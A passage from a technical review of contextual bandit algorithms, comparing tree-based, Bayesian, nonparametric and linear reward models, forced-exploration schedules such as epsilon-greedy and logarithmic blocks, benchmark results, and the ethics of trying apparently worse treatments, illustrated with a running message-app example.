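TreeBootstrap had lower regret than LinUCB and its logistic version on two of four classification datasets, Shuttle and Covertype. The linear and logistic methods had lower regret on Adult and Census, using exploration constants that Elmachtoub and colleagues chose in hindsight. The gap in regret kept growing on Shuttle and Covertype but levelled off on Adult and Census, as expected if the trees kept improving and the linear models had reached their limit.

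Nilsson, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Ensembles for Contextual Bandits*, calculate the uncertainty from the leaves. For a random forest in which the leaf of tree $n$ holds $c_n$ rewards with sample variance $s_n^2$, the variance of the prediction is

$$\hat\sigma^2(x)=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^N\frac{s_n^2}{c_n}.$$

This would be correct if the trees' errors were independent. With 100 trees, the standard error is a tenth of a single leaf's, so for the second starting sample, A's shortfall at $x=1$ rises from 11 standard errors to about 110. The UCB version of the algorithm also divides the variance by the total number of observations in the leaves, so its bonus is even smaller.

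Nilsson and colleagues acknowledge that the trees may not be independent. They expect correlations to be small in random forests. For boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it, they call the formula a lower bound on the true variance. They add that a low estimate could help, because UCB algorithms tend to explore too much. A low estimate may help where an arm has plenty of data, but at the edge of its data the trees share nearly all their observations, and underestimating the variance there makes the algorithm explore too little.

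The formula also leaves out disagreement between trees, because it includes only the variance within each leaf. Nilsson and colleagues fit one model to all arms, with the arm as a feature. In the running example, a tree that splits on temperature first may have only B's rewards in its hot leaf, and would then predict 0.5 for A there. A tree that splits on the arm first would predict 0.1. This disagreement is a sign that the data do not determine A's reward on hot days.

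A more principled approach is to put a prior on the trees. *BFTS* (Deng, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), modeling each arm's reward as a sum of 100 small trees. The algorithm draws a whole reward function for each arm from an approximate posterior and plays the arm with the highest drawn reward. In principle, a BART tree can split where the arm has no data, and the empty leaf then takes its value from the prior, which adds uncertainty there. Implementations that require a minimum number of observations in every leaf prevent such splits, so their predictions beyond the data depend on the outermost observations, as in an ordinary forest.

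Deng and colleagues prove that expected regret grows only as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, if the true reward functions are draws from the BART prior, which is a Bayesian form of realizability. They note that ordinary Thompson sampling can explore too little when the model is misspecified, and analyse a variant that favours optimistic draws.

### What the benchmarks test

Deng and colleagues compared their method with several others on classification datasets, where regret is the number of wrong choices. The table gives the average regret after 10,000 rounds (8,124 rounds for Mushroom). The second and third rows give results for Thompson sampling with the variance formula from Nilsson and colleagues.

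| Method | Adult | MagicTelescope | Mushroom | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 1,539 | 1,488 | 54 | 107 |
| Boosted trees | 1,557 | 1,589 | 77 | 170 |
| Random forest | 1,625 | 1,595 | 69 | 176 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 1,756 | 2,087 | 501 | 699 |
| LinUCB | 1,772 | 2,112 | 415 | 767 |
| Neural Thompson sampling | 3,980 | 2,005 | 789 | 395 |

Trees clearly reduce the harm from a wrong functional form. On Mushroom, the linear methods make six to nine times as many mistakes as the best tree-based methods, though the trees' advantage on Adult is modest. In simulations with linear rewards, the linear methods do better than BART.

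These benchmarks don't reproduce the conditions for false certainty, because the contexts arrive in random order and the tree-based methods begin by trying every arm. The simulation by Dimakopoulou and colleagues has the same limitation. Its first 50 observations came from all contexts, with arms chosen at random, so no arm began with a large untried region. The simulation used ten features and three arms, and one arm's reward had jumps and bends that the linear models could not fit even with squared and interaction terms. Over 500 observations, forest-based Thompson sampling had clearly lower regret than ridge regression or LASSO, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero.

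Deng and colleagues also checked the uncertainty estimates directly. In one nonlinear simulation, their 95% intervals contained the true reward 94.4% of the time after 10,000 rounds, while most other methods' intervals contained it much less often. But they measured this at randomly drawn contexts, so the average could still be 94.4% if an arm's intervals never contained the true reward in a region with 5% of contexts.

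In a more realistic test, the benefit of flexibility was small. Deng and colleagues evaluated the algorithms on data from a trial of *Drink Less*, an app for people at risk of hazardous drinking. The trial had sent 349 participants one of two kinds of message, or no message, at random for 30 days. After 10,000 decisions, BART's estimated engagement rate was 38.2% higher than the random policy's, but only 1.5% higher than that of a tuned linear Thompson sampler.

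The neural results depend heavily on implementation. On the Adult dataset, the neural method had a regret of 2,093 in its original publication, about half what Deng and colleagues obtained with the same method. They describe neural bandits in general as sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which are hard to tune while data are still arriving. The neural method beat BART on images of handwritten digits.

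Neural Thompson sampling computes its confidence width with the linear formula, using the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters in place of the features. Deng and colleagues point out that the theory behind this requires unrealistically wide networks, which behave almost like linear models in those gradients. The width therefore relies on the model being correct, as in linear regression.

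### Uncertainty that grows away from the data

Other flexible methods learn about a context only from nearby observations, so their uncertainty is large wherever an arm is untried. The simplest is binning. Rigollet and Zeevi (2010), in *Nonparametric Bandits with Covariates*, divide the contexts into equal bins and run a separate bandit in each. In bin $j$, arm $a$ has the upper bound

$$\bar r_{a,j}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_{a,j}}},$$

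where $n_{a,j}$ is the number of times the algorithm has played the arm in that bin and $\bar r_{a,j}$ is its average reward there. If $n_{a,j}$ is zero, the bound is infinite and the algorithm tries the arm, however much data it has from other bins.

For a horizon of 100,000 rounds and one feature, their rule gives 20 bins. In the running example, the edges of these bins happen to fall exactly at 0.25 and 0.75, so the method can represent the optimal policy. Setting the two arms' upper bounds equal in every bin gives a rough estimate of its regret:

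| Rounds | Greedy with lines | Binning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62.5 | about 77 |
| 10,000 | 625 | about 370 |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | about 1,100 |

Binning does worse at first because it has to separately learn each arm's reward in every bin, but by 100,000 rounds it has lost less than a fifth as much as the greedy algorithm.

*Nearest-neighbour* methods replace fixed bins with the observations closest to the current context. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Bandits for Unbounded Context Distributions*, assume that expected rewards are Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Their upper bound for an arm is

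$$\frac1k\sum_{i\in\mathcal N_k(x)}r_i+b+L\,\rho_k(x),$$

where $\mathcal N_k(x)$ contains the arm's $k$ nearest observations, $b$ allows for noise and $\rho_k(x)$ is the distance to the farthest of the $k$. The last term covers the possible error from using rewards at other contexts, and more observations on cold days do not reduce it on hot days. Zhao and colleagues also propose a version that chooses $k$ separately for each context and sets the bound to infinity if the nearest observation is farther away than $\sqrt{\ln T}/L$.

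In the running example, $L$ is 2. With A's 50 observations on $[0,0.5]$ and $k=10$, the 10 observations nearest $x=1$ have an average reward of 0.1, and the farthest is 0.6 away. Leaving out $b$, which is the same for both arms, A's upper bound is 1.3 and B's is close to 0.5, so the algorithm tries A. If the analyst had set $L$ below about 0.67, A's bound would be lower than B's and the false certainty would return. The method doesn't assume a straight line, but it still requires a correct limit on how fast rewards can change.

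*Gaussian processes* put a prior directly on the reward function. A kernel specifies how strongly the rewards at two contexts are correlated, and with a local kernel the correlation fades over a distance called the length-scale. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the kernel is a standard bell-shaped one with a length-scale of 0.1, the nearest observation of A is five length-scales from $x=1$, so the posterior there is almost identical to the prior. Thompson sampling would then put A above B in about 31% of such contexts, no matter how many cold days were in the data. A length-scale much longer than the whole range would let cold days strongly influence the prediction at $x=1$, and the process could become nearly as overconfident as a line. Deng and colleagues also note that the computation needed for exact inference grows with the cube of the number of rounds.

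### The price of assuming less

A method that learns only from nearby observations needs observations near every context, and the number required grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose an arm has $n$ observations spread evenly over $d$ features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A bin with sides of length $h$ holds about $nh^d$ of them. The average reward in the bin has a random error of order $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$, which shrinks as the bin grows, and a bias of order $h$, because the reward varies within the bin. The two errors are of the same order when $h$ is of order $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, and the prediction error is then also of order $n^{-1/(d+2)}$.

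The loss per round falls at this rate too, so total regret is of order $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$. It is lower if near-ties between arms are rare. A *margin condition* expresses this by requiring that the gap between arms is positive but smaller than $u$ in at most a share $Cu^\alpha$ of contexts, for some constant $C$. Regret is then of order

$$T^{\,1-\frac{\alpha+1}{d+2}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, the gap is below $u$ in a share $2u$ of contexts, so $\alpha=1$ and regret grows only as $T^{1/3}$.

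Rigollet and Zeevi prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their proof uses reward functions with many small bumps, each of which randomly favours one arm or the other. The algorithm must learn about each bump separately because data from one are uninformative about the others. They note that the same limit holds even for a decision-maker who sees both arms' rewards in every round. The limit therefore comes from how little the method assumes about the rewards, not from the missing feedback.

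The table compares this rate with the linear bound of order $d\sqrt T$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last two columns show how many rounds the average loss takes to fall below 0.0625, the permanent loss of the greedy algorithm in the running example.

| Features | Loss per round after a million rounds, correct linear model | Same, Lipschitz rewards, $\alpha=0$ | Rounds to get below 0.0625, $\alpha=0$ | Same, $\alpha=1$ |
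|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 268 million | 16,384 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.32 | $2.8\times10^{14}$ | 17 million |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.53 | $3.1\times10^{26}$ | $1.8\times10^{13}$ |

A local method soon outperforms a badly misspecified linear model when there are only one or two features. With ten features, an app that makes a few hundred thousand decisions might still do better with the linear model, even though the misspecification permanently lowers its reward.

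The rate above requires every part of the range to come up reasonably often. Zhao and colleagues show that when the contexts have heavy tails, much of the regret can come from unusual cases that have few neighbours. With $\alpha=1$ and a single feature drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, the best possible regret grows as $T^{0.6}$ instead of $T^{1/3}$.

Flexibility can also hurt linear models. Dimakopoulou and colleagues simulated three arms with 102 features, of which only two mattered for the choice of arm. Another 51 raised or lowered all three rewards equally, and the remaining 49 had no effect. Ridge regression and LASSO predicted equally well on data with randomly assigned arms, but LASSO had clearly lower regret over 1,000 rounds in the bandit. Ridge used all the features from the start, so its early choices of arm depended on irrelevant ones, which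 made the rewards harder to estimate in later batches. Dimakopoulou and colleagues warn that forests also produce complicated assignment rules.

Forests often learn faster than the worst-case rate suggests because they don't have to split on features that seem irrelevant. A tree that ignores 18 of 20 features can pool observations that differ widely in those 18, so its leaves contain far more data than bins in 20 dimensions would. But the data can show that a feature is irrelevant only within the range they cover. If the indoor message works equally well at every temperature in the data, splitting on temperature won't improve the fit, so the forest will predict the same benefit in a heatwave.

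## How much forced exploration is needed, and what does it cost?

A forest can represent arm A's V shape, but in the running example it can't learn that A works on hot days unless the algorithm tries A on those days. *Forced exploration* means trying arms with some minimum probability or on a fixed schedule, whatever the reward model predicts. Each forced trial of a worse arm loses some reward. The designs below differ mainly in how often they force trials and whether they do so less often over time.

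### Ways to force a trial

Epsilon-greedy with a constant $\varepsilon$ always gives every arm a propensity of at least $\varepsilon/K$ in every context. Many designs shrink $\varepsilon_t$ over time to reduce the reward lost to exploration. If $\varepsilon_t=t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha\le1$, the sum of the $\varepsilon_t$ diverges, so the algorithm keeps trying every arm in every region of contexts, but less and less often. If $\alpha>1$, the sum is finite and the random trials eventually stop.

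When the model is flexible enough, $\varepsilon_t$ can fall at a rate that balances the regret from random choices against the regret from estimation error. With $\varepsilon_t=t^{-1/3}$, random choices add regret of order $T^{2/3}$. By round $t$ there have been about $t^{2/3}$ of them, so estimates based on them have errors of order $t^{-1/3}$, which also add up to order $T^{2/3}$. If near-ties between arms are rare, the regret from estimation depends on the squared error, and $\varepsilon_t=t^{-1/2}$ makes both sources of regret order $\sqrt T$. Arya and Sriperumbudur (2023), in *Kernel ε-Greedy for Multi-Armed Bandits with Covariates*, prove both rates, up to logarithmic factors, for a weighted kernel regression with finitely many coefficients. Their regret bounds remain sublinear for richer kernels, but the true rewards must belong to the class of functions that the kernel defines.

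If the rewards are linear, far fewer forced trials are enough. Goldenshluger and Zeevi, in *A Linear Response Bandit Problem* (2013), fix the rounds of forced sampling in advance. After an initial phase in which the two arms alternate, their algorithm forces a trial of one arm at each of the times

$$t_s=\lfloor e^{qs}\rfloor,\qquad s=1,2,3,\dots$$

and a trial of the other arm one round later. Each arm thus gets roughly $\frac1q\ln t$ forced trials by round $t$. For $q=0.1$, that is some 80 to 90 in 10,000 rounds.

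Bastani and Bayati, in *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*, use a similar schedule for $K$ arms. Forced trials come in blocks, with $m$ trials of each arm per block, and the blocks start after round

$$(2^n-1)\,Km,\qquad n=0,1,2,\dots$$

With two arms and $m=10$, the blocks start after rounds 0, 20, 60, 140, 300 and so on, with the gap between them doubling each time. *DTR Bandit* (2020) uses the same schedule for treatments chosen in two stages.

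Both algorithms keep two regressions for each arm, one fitted to the forced trials only and the other to all of the arm's data. The contexts of forced trials are a random sample of all arriving contexts, so the first regression is easy to analyse, but it has little data. Bastani and Bayati note that an algorithm using only this regression would have regret of at least order $\sqrt T$. Both algorithms use it to discard arms whose prediction is more than $h/2$ below the best, where $h$ is a tuning constant, and then use the regression on all data to choose among the rest. Goldenshluger and Zeevi prove that regret then grows only as $\ln T$ and that no algorithm can do better in general. *Online Learning and Decision-Making under Generalized Linear Model with High-Dimensional Data* (2018) reaches the same rate with random trials that become rarer over time.

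*Clipping* adds a floor to any other rule, by raising every propensity below $p_{\min}$ to $p_{\min}$ and reducing the others to compensate. Applied to a greedy rule, this is epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon=Kp_{\min}$. Guo and Xu apply it to *Boltzmann exploration*, which chooses arms with propensities

$$p(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{\hat f(x,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b}e^{\hat f(x,b)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ determines how strongly the rule favours the arm with the highest predicted reward. Without a floor, an arm's propensity falls exponentially as its predicted reward drops further below the highest. With $\tau=0.1$, the line that predicts A's reward to be 1.5 below B's at $x=1$ gives A a propensity of about 3 in 10 million there.

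The inverse-gap rule of FALCON, from *Bypassing the Monster*, gives an arm with predicted shortfall $g$ the propensity $1/(K+\gamma g)$, which falls much more slowly. If $\gamma=\sqrt t$, the same line gives A a propensity at $x=1$ of about 1 in 150 after 10,000 rounds. The sum of these propensities diverges, so the rule keeps trying A there, unlike Thompson sampling. Under the model's predictions, each arm other than the predicted best adds less than $1/\gamma$ to the expected loss per round.

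### How many trials reach the neglected region

The table compares four designs in the running example. The trials are choices of A above $x=0.75$ made while a forest still predicts 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B there. The cost is the regret from exploration after the forest has learned the optimal policy, counted over the same number of rounds.

| Design | Trials in 10,000 rounds | Cost | Trials in a million rounds | Cost |
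|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 125 | 125 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt t$ | 25 | 25 | 250 | 250 |
| Blocks of ten trials per arm | 23 | 23 | 40 | 40 |
| Inverse gap, $\gamma=\sqrt t$ | 106 | 146 | 1,220 | 1,860 |

In the first three rows, the number of trials of A above 0.75 equals the reward lost because these designs ignore the context. A random choice picks the worse arm half the time, and the average gap between the arms is 0.25, so it loses 0.125 on average. Eight random choices therefore lose 1 and include one such trial, on average. The number of trials under the inverse-gap rule depends on the predictions, and with the line's larger predicted gap, the rule would make only 38 trials in 10,000 rounds instead of 106.

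The logarithmic schedules look efficient here because the neglected region contains a quarter of all contexts. If it contained 1%, epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon=0.1$ would need about 20,000 rounds to make ten trials of A there. The schedule with blocks of ten would need a hundred blocks, and because the gaps between blocks double, the last block would start after more than $10^{31}$ rounds. A small number of trials can therefore be enough for a correct linear model, but a local model needs trials in every region.

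Even for linear rewards, the number of forced trials has to grow with the number of features, $d$. Goldenshluger and Zeevi set $q$ to the smaller of 0.1 and $1/d^2$ in their simulations. With 12 features, this forced more than a thousand trials of each arm in 7,500 rounds. Regret rose by about 11 per unit increase in $\ln T$ with two features and 85 with twelve.

### Choosing the rate

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a flexible model, the algorithm in the running example eventually plays the worse arm in 5% of rounds and loses $0.05\times0.25=0.0125$ per round, compared with 0.0625 without exploration. If the forest's outermost leaf holds ten observations, about 800 rounds are enough to fill it with forced trials of A at covariate values above 0.75, and the forest then ranks A first there. Over 10,000 rounds, total regret is about 170, compared with 625 for the greedy algorithm.

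The best constant $\varepsilon$ depends on how long the algorithm will run. Suppose the model needs $n$ trials of a neglected arm in a region with a share $s$ of contexts, where the algorithm loses $\Delta$ on average by not playing it. Collecting the trials takes about $nK/(s\varepsilon)$ rounds, at a loss of $s\Delta$ per round. If a random choice costs $c$, total regret is roughly

$$\frac{nK\Delta}{\varepsilon}+\varepsilon\,c\,T,\qquad\text{lowest at}\quad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{nK\Delta}{cT}}.$$

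In the example, $n=10$, $\Delta=0.25$ and $c=0.125$, so the best $\varepsilon$ is about 0.06 for 10,000 rounds and 0.006 for a million. The share $s$ cancels because a smaller region takes longer to explore but reduces average reward less in the meantime. The formula does not hold when the waiting time exceeds $T$. For a region with 1% of contexts and $\varepsilon=0.06$, ten trials take over 30,000 rounds, so a deployment of 10,000 rounds would lose reward to exploration and probably end before the exploration was of any use in that region.

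An analyst rarely knows $\Delta$ or $n$ in advance. Exploring too much causes a known, bounded loss, whereas exploring too little can leave the larger loss in place for the whole run. In the example, even exploring at $\varepsilon=0.4$ would lose only 0.05 per round in the long run, compared with 0.0625 for the greedy algorithm.

### Forced trials and a straight line

The same exploration can lower reward if the model is still a line. Suppose the algorithm starts with the policy "A below 0.25", uses $\varepsilon=0.1$ and refits A's line, without weights, to the data from each long epoch. About 14% of A's observations come from above 0.25. They flatten the line from $1-2x$ to about $0.81-0.56x$, which crosses B's reward at $x=0.56$. In the next epoch, the algorithm plays A up to 0.56, including on mild days when A is nearly useless. A's data then come mainly from that wider range, so the fitted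 line becomes steeper again and the cut-off returns to about 0.27. After that, the cut-off alternates between roughly 0.27 and 0.53.

In the first refit, the forced trials correct the prediction at $x=1$ from $-1$ to only about 0.25. B's reward is 0.5, so the algorithm still ranks B higher on hot days. If all epochs are equally long, its average reward is about 0.52 per round, less than the 0.5625 it would get without exploration. Pooling all past data stops the alternation and moves the cut-off to about 0.37, which gives an average reward of about 0.54.

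A decaying $\varepsilon_t$ ends this harm, but it also undoes the correction. With $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt t$, the number of forced trials of A on hot days grows without limit, but their share of A's data shrinks to zero. The pooled line returns to $1-2x$, and the prediction at $x=1$ returns to $-1$. Trying an arm infinitely often in every region is therefore not enough if other observations outweigh those trials in the regression.

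The two-regression design of Goldenshluger and Zeevi avoids this when the forced trials favour one arm clearly enough. In the running example, however, the forced-trial line for A is flat at 0.5, which ties with B, so the algorithm makes every decision using the regression on all data. It ends up with the greedy policy or its mirror image, and a regret of 0.0625 per round. In the variant where A's reward rises to 2 at $x=1$, the forced-trial line is $0.25+x$. With $h=1$, the value in their simulations, the algorithm discards B above $x=0.75$ and gathers data on A there. The regression on all data then leads it to settle on playing A above $x=0.625$, which earns about 0.78, compared with 0.6875 for Epsilon-FALCON.

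The table gives the long-run reward in the original example, starting from 50 observations of A on $[0,0.5]$. The optimal policy earns 0.625.

| Model for A | No forced exploration | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, refitted to each epoch | 0.5625 | 0.52 | 0.5625 |
| Line, all data pooled | 0.5625 | 0.54 | 0.5625 |
| Line, inverse propensity weights | 0.5625 | 0.50 on average | 0.50 on average |
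| Forest | 0.5625 | 0.6125 | 0.625 |

Only the combination of a flexible model and forced trials improves on the greedy policy.

### The case against forcing exploration

Sometimes the contexts vary so much that a greedy algorithm explores without trying to. The *covariate diversity* condition of Bastani and colleagues makes this precise. It requires a constant $\lambda_0>0$ such that, for every vector $u$,

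$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb E_x\big[xx^\top\,\mathbf 1\{x^\top u\ge0\}\big]\Big)\ge\lambda_0,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix. A greedy algorithm with two linear models plays arm 1 when $x^\top(\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2)>0$, so each arm always gets the contexts on one side of some plane through the origin. The condition ensures that the contexts on either side vary in every direction.

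If no context has norm above $x_{\max}$, the condition also implies that each side contains at least a fraction $\lambda_0/x_{\max}^2$ of contexts. Each arm therefore keeps receiving varied data whatever the current estimates are, and both regressions converge. Under a margin condition, the greedy algorithm's regret grows as $\ln T$, which matches the lower bound of Goldenshluger and Zeevi. Contexts drawn uniformly from a bounded region around the origin satisfy the diversity condition, and so do independent features that equal $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.

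The variety of contexts also matters for algorithms that do explore. *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information* proves, for two arms with linear rewards, that the expected number of inferior choices cannot stay bounded unless the contexts satisfy some diversity condition.

The running example violates covariate diversity because its lines have intercepts. An intercept is a feature that always equals 1, so no context has a positive inner product with the vector $u$ that has $-1$ in that position and zeros elsewhere. A greedy algorithm can then rank one arm last in every context and stop playing it.

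Even when covariate diversity holds, the guarantee requires a correct model. Let $x$ be uniform on $[-1,1]$, let arm 1 give a reward of $|x|$ and arm 2 a reward of zero, and fit each arm with a line through the origin. Covariate diversity holds here with $\lambda_0=1/6$, ignoring the trivial case $u=0$. If the first observations of arm 1 have negative $x$, its fitted line is $-x$. The greedy algorithm then plays arm 1 for negative $x$ and arm 2 for positive $x$, and it loses half of the attainable reward forever. Both arms get varied data that fit their lines perfectly, but arm 1 is never observed at positive $x$, where its line is wrong.

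Bastani and colleagues also propose an algorithm, *Greedy-First*, for when diversity is uncertain. It starts greedy and tests whether each arm's data are varied enough for its estimates to converge at the best possible rate. If the test fails, it switches to an algorithm that explores. A test of convergence alone would not detect the problem in the running example, where A's estimates converge to the wrong line.

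### What the bake-off shows about greedy methods

The comparison by Bietti and colleagues is the main empirical argument for doing without forced exploration. On the 330 held-out datasets, RegCB, a confidence-based method that includes LinUCB as a special case, was the only method that significantly beat greedy more often than it significantly lost, and the difference was just 7 datasets. Greedy did especially well on easy datasets, where an ordinary classifier given all the labels makes few mistakes. Bietti and colleagues also found uniform exploration inefficient, so they removed it from Cover, a method that trains several policies and rewards them for choosing actions the others rarely choose. This variant, Cover-NU, explores only among actions that at least one of its policies recommends.

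The ranking of the methods depends on the setup. When Bietti and colleagues coded outcomes as losses of 0 and 1 instead of $-1$ and 0, RegCB's lead over greedy grew from 7 datasets to 64. When they tuned every method separately on each of 530 datasets, Cover-NU beat greedy by a net 93 datasets, although greedy had fewer settings to tune. On small datasets, greedy and RegCB could struggle to find good policies, while Cover-NU explored more efficiently from the start.

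A later comparison on the same kind of data was less favourable to greedy. In *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020), greedy lost to RegCB by a net 122 datasets and to Cover by 127, and roughly tied with epsilon-greedy. According to the paper, around 400 of the datasets have only two actions, and exploration is easy on many of them.

Like the other classification benchmarks, these comparisons are a poor test for permanent errors in unexplored regions, because the contexts arrive in shuffled order. The score also averages over the whole dataset, so a large loss in a rare region barely affects it. Most importantly, the competing methods use the same linear form. In the running example, greedy with a line earns 0.5625 and epsilon-greedy with a line earns at most 0.54, but greedy still permanently loses a tenth of the attainable reward. A benchmark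 that tested only linear methods would rank it first. The bake-off is thus good evidence that exploration often doesn't improve performance with a simple model and ordinary data, but weak evidence that greedy finds the optimal policy.

Bietti and colleagues warn that logs from greedy and the optimistic version of RegCB are unfit for evaluating other policies, because both algorithms choose arms deterministically. A log with known, positive propensities would let the app's developers estimate the value of sending the indoor message on hot days, even if the deployed model could not express that policy.

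### Floors in practice

Guo and Xu recommend a fixed minimum level of exploration for experiments with possibly misspecified models. The usual reason to reduce exploration is that the algorithm has identified the best arm and further trials are wasted. If the model is wrong, exploring less does not bring the policy closer to the optimal one and leaves less data for analysis after the experiment. They report that adaptive health interventions often reserve a fixed share of users for exploration. This preserves statistical power for questions researchers did not specify in advance and lets them update the policy if users change from one trial to the next.

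The logarithmic schedules are particularly weak when responses change over time. With two arms and blocks of ten, one block starts after round 655,340 and the next after round 1,310,700. If users' responses to the indoor message changed in round 700,000, no forced trial could detect it for another 600,000 rounds.

The floor also determines how useful the data are for weighting. With a floor of 0.01, which Guo and Xu used in one simulation, the running example yields 25 trials of A above 0.75 in 10,000 rounds, and a single observation can have a weight of 100. A floor of 0.1 yields 250 trials and limits the weights to 10, but the long-run loss from exploration rises from 0.0025 to 0.025 per round. At a floor of 0.25, exploration would lose as much reward as neglecting the region does.

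Even with a floor on the propensities, runs of the same experiment can settle on different policies. This happened with LinUCB in Guo and Xu's two-context example, which used a floor of 0.01. Guo and Xu therefore combine the floor with a smooth rule such as Boltzmann exploration, whose propensities change gradually with the estimates. They prove that the propensities converge if the estimates do. They also prove that ridge estimates converge under such a rule if the temperature is high enough, even when the reward model is misspecified.

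The Boltzmann rule's smoothness also reduces reward. In the running example, with the correct reward function, a temperature of 0.1 and a floor of 0.05, the rule loses about 0.021 per round, while epsilon-greedy with the same floor loses 0.0125. At a temperature of 0.5, the Boltzmann rule would lose about 0.085, more than the greedy algorithm loses with its misspecified linear model.

Guo and Xu mention that practitioners often prefer a simpler option in early trials, ignoring the context. A bandit without contexts has no reward model to misspecify, and its exploration floor can decay while the propensities remain stable, provided that one arm is better on average. In the running example, the two arms tie on average, and such an algorithm would earn 0.5 per round.

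### Trying an arm that looks worse

Bastani and colleagues note that giving a patient a treatment other than the one estimated to be best may be unethical, and that showing a customer an unsuitable advertisement may permanently lose that customer. Bastani and Bayati examined the risk to patients using real data on warfarin, an anticoagulant whose correct dose varies widely between patients. After 200 patients, their algorithm outperformed physicians' dosing policy. It improved dosing on average but increased the risk of a wrong dose for a small number of patients.

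*Conservative* bandit algorithms limit exploration by requiring total reward to stay close to that of a baseline policy. In the running example, random choices earn 0.5 and the greedy policy earns 0.5625, so a rule that allows a 1% loss relative to the greedy policy would permit $\varepsilon=0.09$. This limit protects users on average, but a user who receives the worse message can lose up to 0.5 in that round.

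One way to protect individuals is to explore only arms that could plausibly be best in the current context. Bietti and colleagues tested a version of epsilon-greedy that does this, and it often outperformed the ordinary version. But if the misspecified model is used to decide which arms are plausible, the rule would exclude the trials that could show the model is wrong.

The decision to try A on hot days therefore has to be based on something other than the model's confidence. If the line is right, A's reward is 1.25 lower than B's on average above $x=0.75$, so ten trials there would lose about 12.5 in total. If A's true reward is V-shaped, the same ten trials could let a flexible model gain 0.0625 per round, which would make up for a loss of that size within 200 rounds. That risk is easy to accept for motivational messages, but even ten trials may be too many for a drug that could cause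 severe harm.

Gradual extension, in which the algorithm tries an arm slightly beyond its current support and stops if the rewards fall, would be safer for the people involved. It would fail in the running example because A's reward falls to zero at $x=0.5$ before it rises again.
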